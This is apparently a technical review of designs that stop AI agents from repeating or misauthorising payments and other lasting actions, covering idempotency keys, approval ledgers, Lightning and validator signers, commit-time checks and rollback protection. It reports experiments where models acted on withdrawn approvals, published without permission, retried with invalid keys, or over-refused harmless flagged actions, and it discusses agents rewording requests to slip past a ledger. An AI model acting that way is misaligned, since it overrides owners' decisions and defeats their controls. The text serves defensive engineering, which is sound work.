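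*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common format for idempotency keys in web services. A service can store a fingerprint of the request along with the key, and it should reject the key if it comes back with different details. It should also report a conflict if a retry arrives while the original request is still running. The proposal is still a draft, but PayPal, Square and the UK's Open Banking interface already use some version of the idea.

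In *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe tells clients to retry after a lost connection with the same key and the same details. A new key can start a second payment. In the first version of its interface, Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may delete them after that. If the client still does not know the outcome after 24 hours, Stripe advises looking up the payment and, if necessary, contacting support, rather than retrying with the old key or a new one. The second version has a 30-day window.

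CapLease's recovery rule needs an addition, because resending the request with the same *k* is safe only while the bank still has *k* on record. The gate must therefore store the time it first sent the payment and the length of time the bank keeps keys. Once that time has passed, the gate must leave the slot in the prepared state until somebody establishes what happened. The gate's ledger cannot make up for the bank's missing record. As Zhu and colleagues put it, a missing capability "is not supplied by the local journal".

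Keys help a lot where they are available. When Li gave every service in the simulation a key option and changed nothing else, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Of 432 retries of a delayed request that reused the original key, none caused a duplicate. Duplicates did follow 68 per cent of the 56 retries where the first attempt had carried no key, and both retries where the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking got 84 per cent of runs right and took about 50 minutes per run, while software that attached keys got 94 per cent right and took a minute and a half.

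The gate should choose the key, because agents can pick the wrong one for trivial reasons. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both the valid key for a timed-out request and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 used the valid key every time. If the gate derives *k* from its own record and includes it in the signed data, the agent no longer chooses the key, and the bank can reject a payment whose key has changed.

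Another research group, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), arrived at much the same arrangement in *Guarded Commits*. A small program called an adapter holds the only credential for the outside action, checks each action against a ledger of approvals, and derives the idempotency key from the hash of the approval record. They too say that exactly one effect is guaranteed only if the receiving system honors the key. Their tests reconstructed approvals from records of past work, so they show that the ledger is feasible, but not that it prevents duplicates in use.

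### How CapLease performed

The 39.8 per cent rate of repeated requests in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* is an average over three model families, 282 high-risk actions and four kinds of uncertain outcome. Lost acknowledgements led to the most repeats. The rate was 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result and 24 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent. Each model family's rate was between 36 and 44 per cent.

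These figures measure repeated requests, so they do not predict how often agents would pay twice. Li counted repeated effects, and Li's agents were explicitly told to do everything exactly once and usually had a way to check. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates in the cases that a check could resolve rose from 29 to 51 per cent for the weaker models, but only from 4 to 7 per cent for the frontier ones. Better models have made the simple lost acknowledgement much less dangerous, but they have not solved the delayed request, where a gate and a cooperative sink matter most.

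The CapLease paper also tests several systems on 282 workflows, each with four kinds of failure. One system, Server Ledger, is a version of CapLease that keeps the approval's details on the server and gives the agent's software only an authenticated reference to them. Another, AIRGuard, checks an action's authority just before the action runs. The table gives the percentage of failures that each system let through.

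| System | Unauthorised first action | Details changed after approval | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CapLease's ledger alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIRGuard | 1.1 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server Ledger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that a reliable ledger is not enough, because it limits an unauthorised payment to one use but still lets that payment through. The result for SUDP is harsher than the protocol deserves, because the test let one confirmation produce any number of grants, whereas Yu and colleagues require a new signature for each. The 100 per cent rate applies if software signs automatically. If a person signs, the rate would depend on how often that person approved the second prompt, which the test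 did not measure.

Most of the other zeros in the table follow from how the systems work, since a ledger that permits one record per approval will not create two. The crash tests are better evidence, because mistakes in such software tend to appear when it stops halfway. In 12,000 schedules, the researchers killed and restarted processes at twelve points. No used approval became usable again, no approval exceeded its allowed admissions, and with an idempotent sink no effect happened twice. When they replaced the sink with one that ignored keys, duplicates appeared, as expected from the third limit. They also tested budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses. Every legitimate budget could be used in full, so the system was not achieving safety by refusing everything.

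The most worrying result is how often CapLease fails when the information it trusts is wrong. It checks only the tools that a policy marks as having lasting effects. In 9,584 test cases, correct labels led to no unsafe executions. Labelling tools with side effects as read-only made 97.1 per cent of the cases unsafe, because the actions bypassed the check. Treating outside text as if it came from the user made 94.1 per cent unsafe. Signing the labels prevents an attacker from changing them. In a separate test, signed labels stopped all 27 attempts to relabel a high-risk tool, and unsigned ones stopped none. But a signature does not help if the person who wrote the label made a mistake. A company should therefore treat every tool as having lasting effects until someone has checked that it does not.

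### Two wordings of one payment

The rule of one record for each σ and *e* works only if the ledger recognises a repeat. An agent that retries a payment may describe it differently, for example by writing 500 as 500.00, putting spaces in the account number, or identifying the supplier by its customer number. A canonical form that only fixes the order of the fields does not remove these differences, so someone has to write rules for each tool that define which differences matter.

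*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* reports a test of such rules on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of requests with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognised from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent, or from about 45 pairs to 3. They never confused two requests with different effects, though with 324 such pairs the true error rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. Confusing two requests would be at least as serious as missing a match, since an approval for one payment could then authorise another. CapLease rejects a request when the rules cannot determine its identity.

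A rate of 0.9 per cent may be low enough for an agent that rewords a request by accident. It is a much weaker guide to the risk from an agent that is trying to get a second payment, because that agent can keep trying wordings until it finds one of the three.

CapLease checks that *e* belongs to the σ in the request, so an agent that rewords the request cannot reuse Monday's confirmation and has to ask the manager again. If the manager agrees, the ledger creates a new approval with a new budget. It would do this even if the wording were identical, because it has to allow next month's payment to the cleaner. The remaining danger is that the manager confirms a second time when they should not. The gate could reduce this danger by showing the manager any earlier payment for the same invoice, which is another reason to include the invoice number in the approval.

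Designers can also restrict how the agent words its requests. If it can only ask the gate to carry out approval A, the gate takes the amount and the account from its own record, leaving the agent nothing to reword. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit the harm from failing to recognise that two cases are equivalent. Their system can reuse an earlier human decision only if the new case matches exactly after simple normalisation. Otherwise, the case goes to a person, which takes a few minutes of their time. Treating different cases as the same remains dangerous in their system too.

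### An ordinary server did as well

Server Ledger prevented every replay that CapLease prevented, including simultaneous attempts to use the same approval and attempts to revoke an approval at the moment of use. The two systems store the same records and move them through the same states. CapLease also gives the agent's software a signed document describing the approval. This is convenient when several programs need to read the approval, but it adds no protection against replay. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* concludes that the protection comes from the durable record.

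Neither system used special hardware. The ledger was an ordinary SQL database, and it took 0.92 milliseconds on average to move one use from issued to committed. A company that trusts the server and everyone who can administer it does not need a hardware gate to stop its agents from paying twice.

The argument for hardware starts with what the experiments take on trust. They assume that an attacker cannot forge a ledger entry, and they treat rollback as a failure of the trusted system, outside the guarantee. If only the signing key were in hardware, an agent that controlled the server could forge an entry or roll back the ledger and get A signed again. Saved state is a weak place to keep this record even without an intruder. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten systems for running agents and found that in five, restoring a run's saved state let a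 used approval execute again.

To improve on Server Ledger, a device must therefore protect the record as well as the key, either by storing the record or by detecting changes to it. The device itself must also check the record before signing. No device can correct a tool's mistaken read-only label or make a bank honour a key that the bank ignores.

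## Refusing actions that have been superseded

Consumption is the easiest reason for refusal for a gate to record, because the gate consumes the approval itself by signing. The other reasons come from outside the gate. An approval *expires* when the time written in it passes. This requires no action from anyone, but the gate needs a clock that the agent cannot set. Revocation requires a decision to withdraw the approval, and supersession requires a decision to replace it, as B replaces A on Tuesday.

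The gate refuses A in all these cases, but the right next step depends on why A is invalid. If A has been consumed, a further request to pay the same invoice is suspect, because the company has probably paid it already. If A has expired, the company still owes the money and the manager can renew the approval on the same terms. If A has been revoked, somebody decided against the payment, so the gate should wait for a new decision. If B has superseded A, the company still owes the money, but on B's terms. If the gate records only "invalid", the manager cannot tell from the record which case applies.

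### Reissues, reversals and rival approvals

Suppose that on Wednesday the supplier writes again to say that the lower price was a mistake and the new bank account isn't open yet, and asks the company to pay 500 dollars to the old account after all. The manager agrees. The new approval, C, is identical to A in every detail. If the gate kept a list of hashes of superseded payments and refused anything that matched, it would permanently block this legitimate payment.

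The gate should therefore refuse A by its approval number, not its content. This means that a return to an earlier plan has to be a new decision with a new number. An "undo" button that reinstated the old approval would be simpler for the manager, but it would also make valid every old token for A that is still in a queue or in the agent's notes. If the approval service crashes and resends A, however, the manager has made no new decision, so the message must carry A's old number.

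Two managers can also approve the same invoice without knowing about each other, one for 500 dollars to the old account and one for 450 to the new. Neither meant to replace the other's approval, and the order in which the messages arrive is weak evidence of which is right. The gate is poorly placed to resolve this, but the service that records approvals can ask the later manager, before it issues a number, whether the new approval replaces the earlier one. If the two approvals have identical details, the company may prefer to treat them as alternatives. Either is then enough to pay the debt once, and if one manager withdraws, the other's approval still stands.

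A "never re-authorise" rule can therefore apply to the approval or to the action. It should always apply to the approval. Once A is consumed, revoked or superseded, that approval number never becomes valid again. The rule should apply to the action only when the action would be wrong whoever approved it. If the old account turns out to belong to a thief, no manager should be able to approve a payment to it by clicking through a prompt. The gate should then block the account number rather than individual payments, since the thief could get around a blocked payment by asking for one cent less. Similarly, a fresh approval should be enough for an ordinary return to last month's software release, but the gate should refuse a return to a release with a known security hole even with a fresh approval.

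### A version number for each debt

The rule for approvals needs very little memory. For each debt, identified by the supplier and the invoice number, the gate stores the highest version number it has accepted, *n*, the hash of the payment approved under that version, *h*, and a status. The status is *open*, *signed*, *paid* or *closed*. A new debt starts with *n* = 0 and the status closed. The approval service numbers the approvals for each debt 1, 2, 3 and so on, and signs them. The gate then follows these rules:

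1. When an approval with version *v* arrives, the gate ignores it if *v* ≤ *n*. If *v* > *n* and the status is open or closed, the gate sets *n* to *v*, stores the new *h* and sets the status to open. If the status is signed, the approval waits until the gate learns what happened to the payment. If the status is paid, the gate rejects the approval and alerts the manager.
2. A withdrawal is a new version with no payment attached. It follows the first rule, except that it leaves the status closed.
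3. When the agent asks to pay under version *v*, the gate signs only if *v* = *n*, the status is open and the payment's hash equals *h*. It saves the status as signed before it releases the signature.
4. If the agent retries while the status is signed, the gate returns the same signature with the same idempotency key. It stops doing so if a higher version is waiting.
5. A receipt from the bank changes the status to paid. A definite rejection changes it to closed.

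| Event | *n* | Status | The gate's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: approval A arrives as version 1 | 1 | open | Accepts A |
| Tuesday: approval B arrives as version 2 | 2 | open | Accepts B |
| Wednesday: the agent asks to pay under A | 2 | open | Refuses, because 1 < 2 |
| Wednesday: the agent asks to pay under B | 2 | signed | Signs 450 dollars to the new account |
| The reply is lost and the agent asks again | 2 | signed | Returns the same signature |
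| The bank's receipt arrives | 2 | paid | Records the payment |
| Friday: the agent finds A in an old message | 2 | paid | Refuses |

The rule also works when messages arrive in the wrong order. If B reaches the gate first, *n* goes straight to 2, and A then arrives as version 1 and changes nothing. The gate does not need a list of everything that B replaced.

This works less well if the gate already signed A on Monday. The gate can't take back that signature, so B has to wait. If the bank paid A, the manager gets an alert and has to recover 50 dollars from the supplier, which is better than finding out later that the company paid both. The gate also depends on someone recording the change correctly. If the manager agrees the new terms by telephone and never records B, or records it under another invoice number, the gate will sign A on Wednesday.

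The agent must not choose version numbers, because an approval numbered one billion would block every real one after it. Each debt also needs its own number. With a single number for the whole company, the gate would refuse an approval for the cleaner that was delayed in the network if a later approval for the supplier arrived first. This assumes that nobody can restore an older value of *n*.

### Revoked states in the Lightning network

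The Lightning network, which carries Bitcoin payments, applies a rule of this kind to every payment. *A Formally Verified Lightning Network* (Fabiański, Stefański and Thyfronitis Litos, 2025) explains how its payment channels work. Two parties put coins into a joint account on the blockchain. They then pay each other by agreeing on a new split of the account, without using the blockchain. Each party holds a *commitment transaction* that reflects the current split, and can publish it at any time to close the channel and collect its share.

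Suppose the split is 600 to 400 and the first party pays 100, which makes it 500 to 500. The old transaction is still valid under the blockchain's rules. The first party could publish it and get the 100 back, much as an agent could present A to a bank that has no record of B.

Lightning deters this with a penalty. Core Lightning's *commitment_revocation*, part of the manual for one of the main Lightning programs, lists the steps of an update. The parties propose a new state, exchange signatures for it, verify them, and then exchange secrets that revoke the old state. If a party later publishes a revoked state, the other has a limited time to use the secret to take all the coins in the channel. Each state has its own number, so if the second party pays the 100 back, the split returns to 600 to 400 under a new number, and the earlier 600 to 400 state remains revoked.

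The penalty also puts honest owners at risk, because an attacker who takes over a company's Lightning software, called a node, can publish a revoked state and forfeit the company's funds to the other party, who may be the same attacker. Moving the keys to a separate device does not prevent this if the device signs whatever the node submits. *Blind Signing Considered Harmful* (Devrandom, 2022) argues that such a device makes things worse, because the owner can now lose the funds through a break-in at either the node or the signer. Devrandom's alternative is the Validating Lightning Signer (VLS), an open-source signer that checks each request against more than 50 rules, many of which depend on what it has signed before. For example, it never signs a revoked state and never revokes a state that it has signed for publication.

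In the program's source code (lightning_signer's *channel.rs*), the signer stores the number of the next state it expects for each channel. It revokes state *n* by releasing the secret for *n*, and does this only if the stored number is at least *n* + 2. By then it has already accepted state *n* + 1 with the other party's signature, so the owner always has a safe state to publish. For example, if the stored number is 4, the signer will release the secrets for states 0 to 2 but not for state 3.

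When the node requests a signature on the other party's next state, the signer receives the amounts and rebuilds the transaction itself. It checks the result against its rules, produces the signature, checks the payments, advances the stored number, saves the record and only then returns the signature. If any check fails, the number stays the same. According to a comment in the code, the node should save its own state before it requests a revocation, because nobody can safely roll back a revocation once the secret has been revealed.

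A retry must match the original. The Core Lightning issue report *Channel State Splitbrain, And VLS policy-commitment-retry-same* argues against a proposal to let the signer accept any alternative version of the latest state, because a counterparty who had secretly taken over the node could use such alternatives to steal funds. The signer therefore has to enforce the rule even when the node has settled on a different version of the state.

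VLS also has a permissive mode that switches these refusals off. In that mode, breaking a rule does not produce an error, and the code releases a secret it would otherwise withhold. This is useful for testing, but if the owner leaves the mode on, the signer will approve requests that break its rules.

#### What the security review found

*A security review of Validating Lightning Signer architecture and code* (Riard, 2023) reported six critical weaknesses. Three let an attacker turn the channel's money into transaction fees, which go to whoever adds the next block to the blockchain. The signer accepted an outdated type of channel with a known flaw of this kind, set no limit on the total of payments too small to settle individually, and did not stop an attacker from inflating transaction sizes and fee rates. Two more involved payments in transit through several channels. The signer did not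 require a reasonable gap between the deadlines for the incoming and outgoing halves of a payment, so an attacker could collect the same money twice. It also did not check a time lock on the transaction that recovers an unclaimed payment. The sixth weakness was that the signer accepted an older format of funding transaction that let the other party freeze the whole channel.

The project already knew about these problems and undertook to fix them. None of Riard's six findings was a failure to refuse a revoked state. Fabiański and colleagues later produced a machine-checked proof that an honest party in a Lightning channel never loses its funds. The proof covers a simplified version without transaction fees or payments that pass through several channels, and five of the six findings involve one of those omitted features. Engineers seem to understand the numbering of states well, and the money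 is lost through the terms of a current state. A payment gate can fail in the same way if it correctly signs version 2 but doesn't detect a 400-dollar charge in the bank's fee field.

VLS is software, so the protection depends on where the owner runs it. According to OpenSats' *Validating Lightning Signer*, a page from a charity that funds the project, Blockstream uses VLS in a hosted service called Greenlight, where the node runs in Blockstream's cloud and the signer runs on the customer's device. This setup is closer to a real gate than most designs for agents, because the key, the checks and the stored numbers are together on that device, separate from the node.

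However, OpenSats describes a version 1.0 of the signer, for full use with real money, as still to come. According to the version 0.14 notes (Validating Lightning Signer, 2025), the signer cannot recover if its record is lost. The notes also warn that it does not fully track the blockchain, so a malicious node could still steal by staying silent when the other party publishes a revoked state, since the penalty works only if somebody is watching. When it announced the beta version, Validating Lightning Signer advised users to try the signer on a test network or with limited funds.

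### Validators that must not vote twice

Some other blockchains rely on *validators*, computers that propose and vote on new blocks. Each validator pledges money, and the network takes some of it if the validator signs two conflicting messages, a penalty Ethereum calls slashing. Here "never re-authorise" applies to the action itself, because no manager's approval can make a conflicting vote safe.

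Ethereum's signing programs keep a record to prevent it. The simplest version is in Teku's *slashing protection*, a page from the manual of one such program, and it consists of three numbers. Blocks belong to numbered time slots, and the validator signs a block only if its slot is greater than that of the last block it signed. A vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target, and both are numbered by epoch, a longer unit of time. The validator signs a vote only if

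source ≥ last source, and target > last target.

If the last source is 2290 and the last target is 3247, the next vote needs a source of at least 2290 and a target of at least 3248. These conditions prevent both kinds of conflict that Ethereum punishes. Two different votes cannot have the same target because the target always rises. One vote cannot span another, starting earlier and ending later, because a new vote never starts or ends before the old one.

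Sproul, Saint-Leger and Ryan (2020), in *EIP-3076*, specify a file for moving a validator's record from one signing program to another, along with rules that the new program must follow. It must refuse any message that conflicts with one in the file. It must also refuse:

- a block whose slot is at or below the lowest slot in the file,
- a vote whose source is below the lowest source in the file,
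- a vote whose target is at or below the lowest target in the file.

Nobody knows what the validator signed before the file begins, so the new program has to assume that any message for that period could conflict with one already signed. The one exception to the rules about slots and targets is that the program may sign an identical message again, which it recognises by its hash.

Sproul and colleagues distinguish complete records, which hold every signed message, from minimal records, which hold only the latest. Both are safe. A minimal record is simpler but causes some harmless messages to be refused, such as a block for slot 99 when the validator has signed one for slot 100 but nothing for slot 99. The version number for debts is a minimal record. The manager wants the extra refusals in this case, because an older approval should fail whether or not anyone used it.

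A weakness of a minimal record is that one wrongly high number blocks every correct number below it. Sproul and colleagues mention validators whose clocks ran fast, and give the example of one that is a day, or 225 epochs, ahead. If that validator signs a vote, the highest number in its record is a day in the future, and after someone corrects the clock, it must refuse to vote until the real time catches up.

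Tendermint KMS, a signing service for another family of blockchains, applies the rule to a position with three parts. Each block has a height, the validators may need several rounds to agree on it, and each round has several steps. *tmkms 0.15.0* compares each request with the last one it accepted. It refuses if the height is lower, if the height is equal and the round is lower, or if both are equal and the step is lower. Within one round, it also refuses a vote for a different block, except that a validator may move from "no block" to a particular block at a later step. A request with the same position and block passes, so retries work.

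Tendermint KMS can keep its key in a hardware security module, but its record of what it has signed is an ordinary file on the host's disk. If the file is missing, the program fails open by creating a new one that starts at height zero, so anyone who can delete the file can erase the signer's record of its votes. According to its documentation, nothing prevents double signing if an operator runs several copies at once, each with its own file.

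Blockchain signers have one large advantage over a payment gate. The protocol assigns heights and slots, and these numbers determine which messages compete with each other. With payments, someone has to judge whether two invoices are for the same debt.

### When the facts change and nobody issues a new approval

A version number goes up only when someone records a new decision. But an approval can also go out of date when something it relied on changes, for example if the supplier closes its account before the manager hears of it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a stricter test for AI agents, called *commit-time authorisation*. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, one complete and current justification must cover exactly that effect. A justification consists of a live approval, the facts that the approval depended on, any steps that had to finish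 first, a match between the request and what was approved, and permission to use the chosen route. Santos-Grueiro built and tested only software.

Many systems already make a weaker check. Before applying a change, they confirm that the target is still at the version the agent read. If an agent prepares a software release and the owner then withdraws the only approval, this check still passes and the release goes out, because the code, destination and specification have not changed. The release and approval records belong to different owners, and a change to one does not update the other. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, a standard web version check let the unauthorised change through in all 15 runs after the approval was withdrawn.

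Checking more facts does not help if the system checks them separately. For example, someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3. If the system checks whether any approval is still live, approval 3 passes. If it then checks whether any approval refers to the current version, approval 4 passes. Both checks succeed, even though no live approval refers to version 8.

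The difference lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. The faulty check is

for every required fact, there is some approval for which it holds,

and the correct one is

there is some approval for which every required fact holds.

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, enforces the correct version by requiring each service's signed statement to name the justification it belongs to. Statements that name different justifications cannot be combined. Santos-Grueiro proved in the proof checker Lean that the separate check can accept an unauthorised action even when every service is honest. The debt rule described above would also stop this example, because approval 4 would have raised the number and permanently invalidated approval 3. But the rule would not detect a changed fact that has no approval attached, so a gate for complicated actions needs both methods. So far, pooling has appeared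 only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed to demonstrate it.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about other mismatches between approvals and actions in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 cases, nothing changed between approval and action, but the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments that the screen had left out. In the other five, the product still treated the approval as valid after a change that should have ended it. In one of these, OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. In another, a queued action still ran after the owner had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw alone, so they can't be used to estimate how common these faults are.

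### What agents did when approvals changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes for themselves. Five models each worked through 18 tasks on local services, under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a short factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change when nothing in the service prevented it.

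| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its figures come from a selected group of runs. The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent could not have discovered the change, so completing the task would always count against it. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, but GPT still took the unauthorised action in 8, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

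The notice worked very well for the three stronger models. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice came from runs in which it prepared and made the change before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it, and GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. A company should therefore notify its agents of changes rather than wait for them to ask, although an owner can always withdraw an approval just after the agent's last check.

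A model that obeys notices may also refuse harmless actions. In a simpler test, the models saw a record with or without an "invalid" flag and had to commit or abort. GPT committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 of the harmless ones because the test did not allow it to check again. Qwen committed 207 of the 215.

Ordinary measures of success do not detect when an agent acts on an approval that has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it is based only on the final state of the database.

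#### After a refusal

A gate that refuses a stale approval leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In one experiment, agents fixed a bug in a program, tested the fix and asked to publish it, but the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. When the publishing service checked only the code's version, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs, with code that passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval, it refused every time. The agents then published to a separate staging system in 11 of the runs and stopped in the other. Publishing to staging was allowed because it had its own approval and the instructions named it as the fallback. The result is encouraging, but the agents had been given an alternative, and none had been trying to get the release past the gate.

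On the local services, each model also had 108 runs in which the approval or a fact behind it was due to change and the service checked authority before every write. In 42 of these runs the model had a legitimate way to proceed, such as renewing an outdated fact, and in the other 66 the right response was to stop. GPT found the legitimate way in 30 of the 42, Fable in 29 (its provider blocked the other 13), Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

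Agents can also invalidate their own approvals. When an approver allowed two changes to the same ticket at version 7, all five models submitted both in one message. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, applied the second change anyway, but its protected version refused it. Whether such a refusal is useful depends on what the version number covers. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the agent had never read also caused three or four refusals for each model. The designer of a payment gate must also choose what the version number covers. If correcting a telephone number in the supplier's record cancels every pending payment, managers will soon approve the replacements without reading them.

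### How long a revocation takes to arrive

A service that holds both the approval and the thing to be changed can check the approval and make the change in a single step, so a revocation takes effect at once. But a manager's approval and a bank's ledger are in different places. The agent's software could ask the approval service just before it pays, but the manager might revoke the approval between the answer and the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this kind of check caught approvals that had already been revoked but missed every one revoked just afterwards.

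The solution is a *reservation*. The approval service checks the approval and issues a single-use permit for one exact effect. The permit expires after a time τ, and the sink uses it up in the same step as the change. If each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the sink can accept the permit no later than τ + 2ε after its issue. Revoking the approval during that period does not stop the sink from accepting the permit. In one test, a service issued a permit at tick 10, expiring at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the sink still accepted the permit at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

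A short τ makes revocation faster but wastes more permits. About 97 per cent of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond limit when each worker ran as its own process and the two services ran on separate cloud machines. Almost none did when sixteen workers shared one process on a desktop computer, because requests waited about a third of a second inside the client. Changing τ does not help workers that compete for the same object. In every burst of sixteen attempts to change one ticket, one succeeded and the other fifteen correctly failed the version check.

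A hardware gate's signature on a payment is a reservation. If the gate signs A on Monday evening and B arrives on Tuesday morning, the bank can still pay A for as long as it accepts the signature. The signed data should therefore include an expiry time, which the bank has to enforce. An expiry time also settles the difficult case in the debt rule, where B is waiting behind a payment whose outcome is unknown. Once the expiry time and the clock margin have passed, a stuck request can no longer run. If the bank's records have caught up by then and show no payment, the gate can close A and open B.

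## Keeping the gate's memory from being wound back

The version number protects the company only while nobody can restore an older copy of the gate's record. Suppose the gate keeps that record in a file, and a backup program copies the file every night. Monday night's copy lists approval A as version 1, with the status open. B arrives on Tuesday as version 2, and on Wednesday the gate refuses a request that relies on A. If someone restores Monday's copy an hour later and the request is made again, A is the latest version on record, its status is open and the payment's hash matches. The gate therefore signs the payment of 500 dollars to the old account, although its key and program have not changed.

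Encrypting or signing the file doesn't help, because Monday's copy is a genuine one that the gate itself produced. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this rollback from ordinary replay. In a replay, the attacker sends an old message to a device that may still have a record of it, whereas a rollback returns the device's memory to an earlier state. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a protected program that holds an account balance of 300. The attacker sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, restarts the program from its first saved state, and sends 100 to a third. Rollback can also happen by accident, since an operator who restores a virtual machine after a disk failure also rolls back any gate running on it.

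### A little memory inside, the record outside

A device that stored its whole record internally would mostly avoid the problem, but secure chips have little storage. The 2011 TPM specification required only 1,280 bytes of protected permanent memory, and other system features used some of that. At about 40 bytes per debt, a chip with that minimum could hold roughly 30 debts.

The device can instead leave the record on an ordinary disk and store just enough to recognise the latest copy. One method uses a *monotonic counter*, a number that the hardware can increase but never decrease. Each time the record changes, the device advances the counter, writes the new value into the record and authenticates the record with a secret key. It accepts only a record whose number equals the counter. If Monday's copy has the number 1041 and the counter is at 1042, the device refuses it.

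The device can also store a hash of the record. A hash identifies one exact record, whereas two records can have the same counter value, and this difference matters when the power fails. But the device has to overwrite the hash every time the record changes, so anyone who can write to that memory can restore an old hash. No one, including the operator, can make a counter go down, so a careful design uses both the hash and a counter.

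Hashing a long record for every payment would be slow. A mailing-list post about hardware signers for the Lightning network (ZmnSCPxj, 2020) describes the usual solution, a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte value, the root, remains. The device stores only the root. To use one entry out of a million, the host sends that entry and about 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes). The device recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the stored one. It then changes the entry and computes the new root from the same hashes.

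The host must also prove any claim that an entry is absent. Otherwise it could falsely tell the gate that A's debt is new, and the gate would restart that debt at version 0. If the entries are sorted, the host can prove absence by presenting the two adjacent entries that the debt would fall between.

ZmnSCPxj also explains why a signer needs at least a little memory of its own. If the signer asked the host for the current state, the host could invent one. If it asked for the entire history, the host could leave out the last few steps, and a signer with no network connection could not detect the omission.

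### When the power fails between two writes

No single write can update both the device and the disk. Suppose the counter is at 7 and record 7 lists A as open. The agent asks to pay A, and the gate prepares record 8, in which A is signed. Then the power fails after the first of the two writes.

| Order of writes | State after the failure | What happens on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Counter first, then record | Counter at 8, latest record on disk is 7 | The device refuses record 7, and record 8 does not exist |
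| Record first, then counter | Counter at 7, records 7 and 8 both available | The device accepts record 7, in which A is still open |

The first order risks lockout. Parno and colleagues point out that if this happens, the counter will always be ahead of any record anyone can supply, so the device will refuse forever.

The second order risks replay if the gate releases the signature together with record 8, before the counter reaches 8. An attacker who cuts the power at that moment has a signed payment that is missing from the gate's memory. The gate can prevent this by holding the signature until the counter reaches 8. A power failure before then loses only an unfinished request, which the agent can make again.

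Holding the signature back is not enough if the device checks only the record's number. Suppose the attacker cuts the power once record 8 is on disk, restarts the gate from record 7 and asks it to pay a different invoice, X. The gate prepares another record 8, which lists X as signed and A as unpaid. The attacker now lets the counter move, and the gate releases the signature for X. There are then two genuine records with the number 8. The earlier one lists X as unpaid, so if the attacker presents it, the gate will sign X again. Checking a stored hash as well prevents this, because the two records have different hashes.

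ZmnSCPxj's procedure combines these precautions. The device computes the new root and signs the old and new roots as a pair. The host saves the new data, keeps the old data and returns the signed pair to the device. The device checks that the old root matches the one it holds, then replaces it in one indivisible write. The host deletes the old data only after that write. If the power fails at any point, the host reads the device's current root and supplies the matching data. A payment gate would release its signature only after replacing the root.

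Parno and colleagues warn that a two-step scheme can leak information before the second step. An attacker can try a password, measure how long the device took or how large the new record is, and then never confirm the attempt, so the device would not count a wrong guess. A gate that checks a manager's PIN should therefore save the attempt before checking the PIN.

### Memoir and the limits of TPM memory

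Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues built, updates the device first and still avoids lockout. Instead of a count, the device stores a summary of every request it has ever received:

*S*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*S*<sub>n−1</sub>, *r*<sub>n</sub>)

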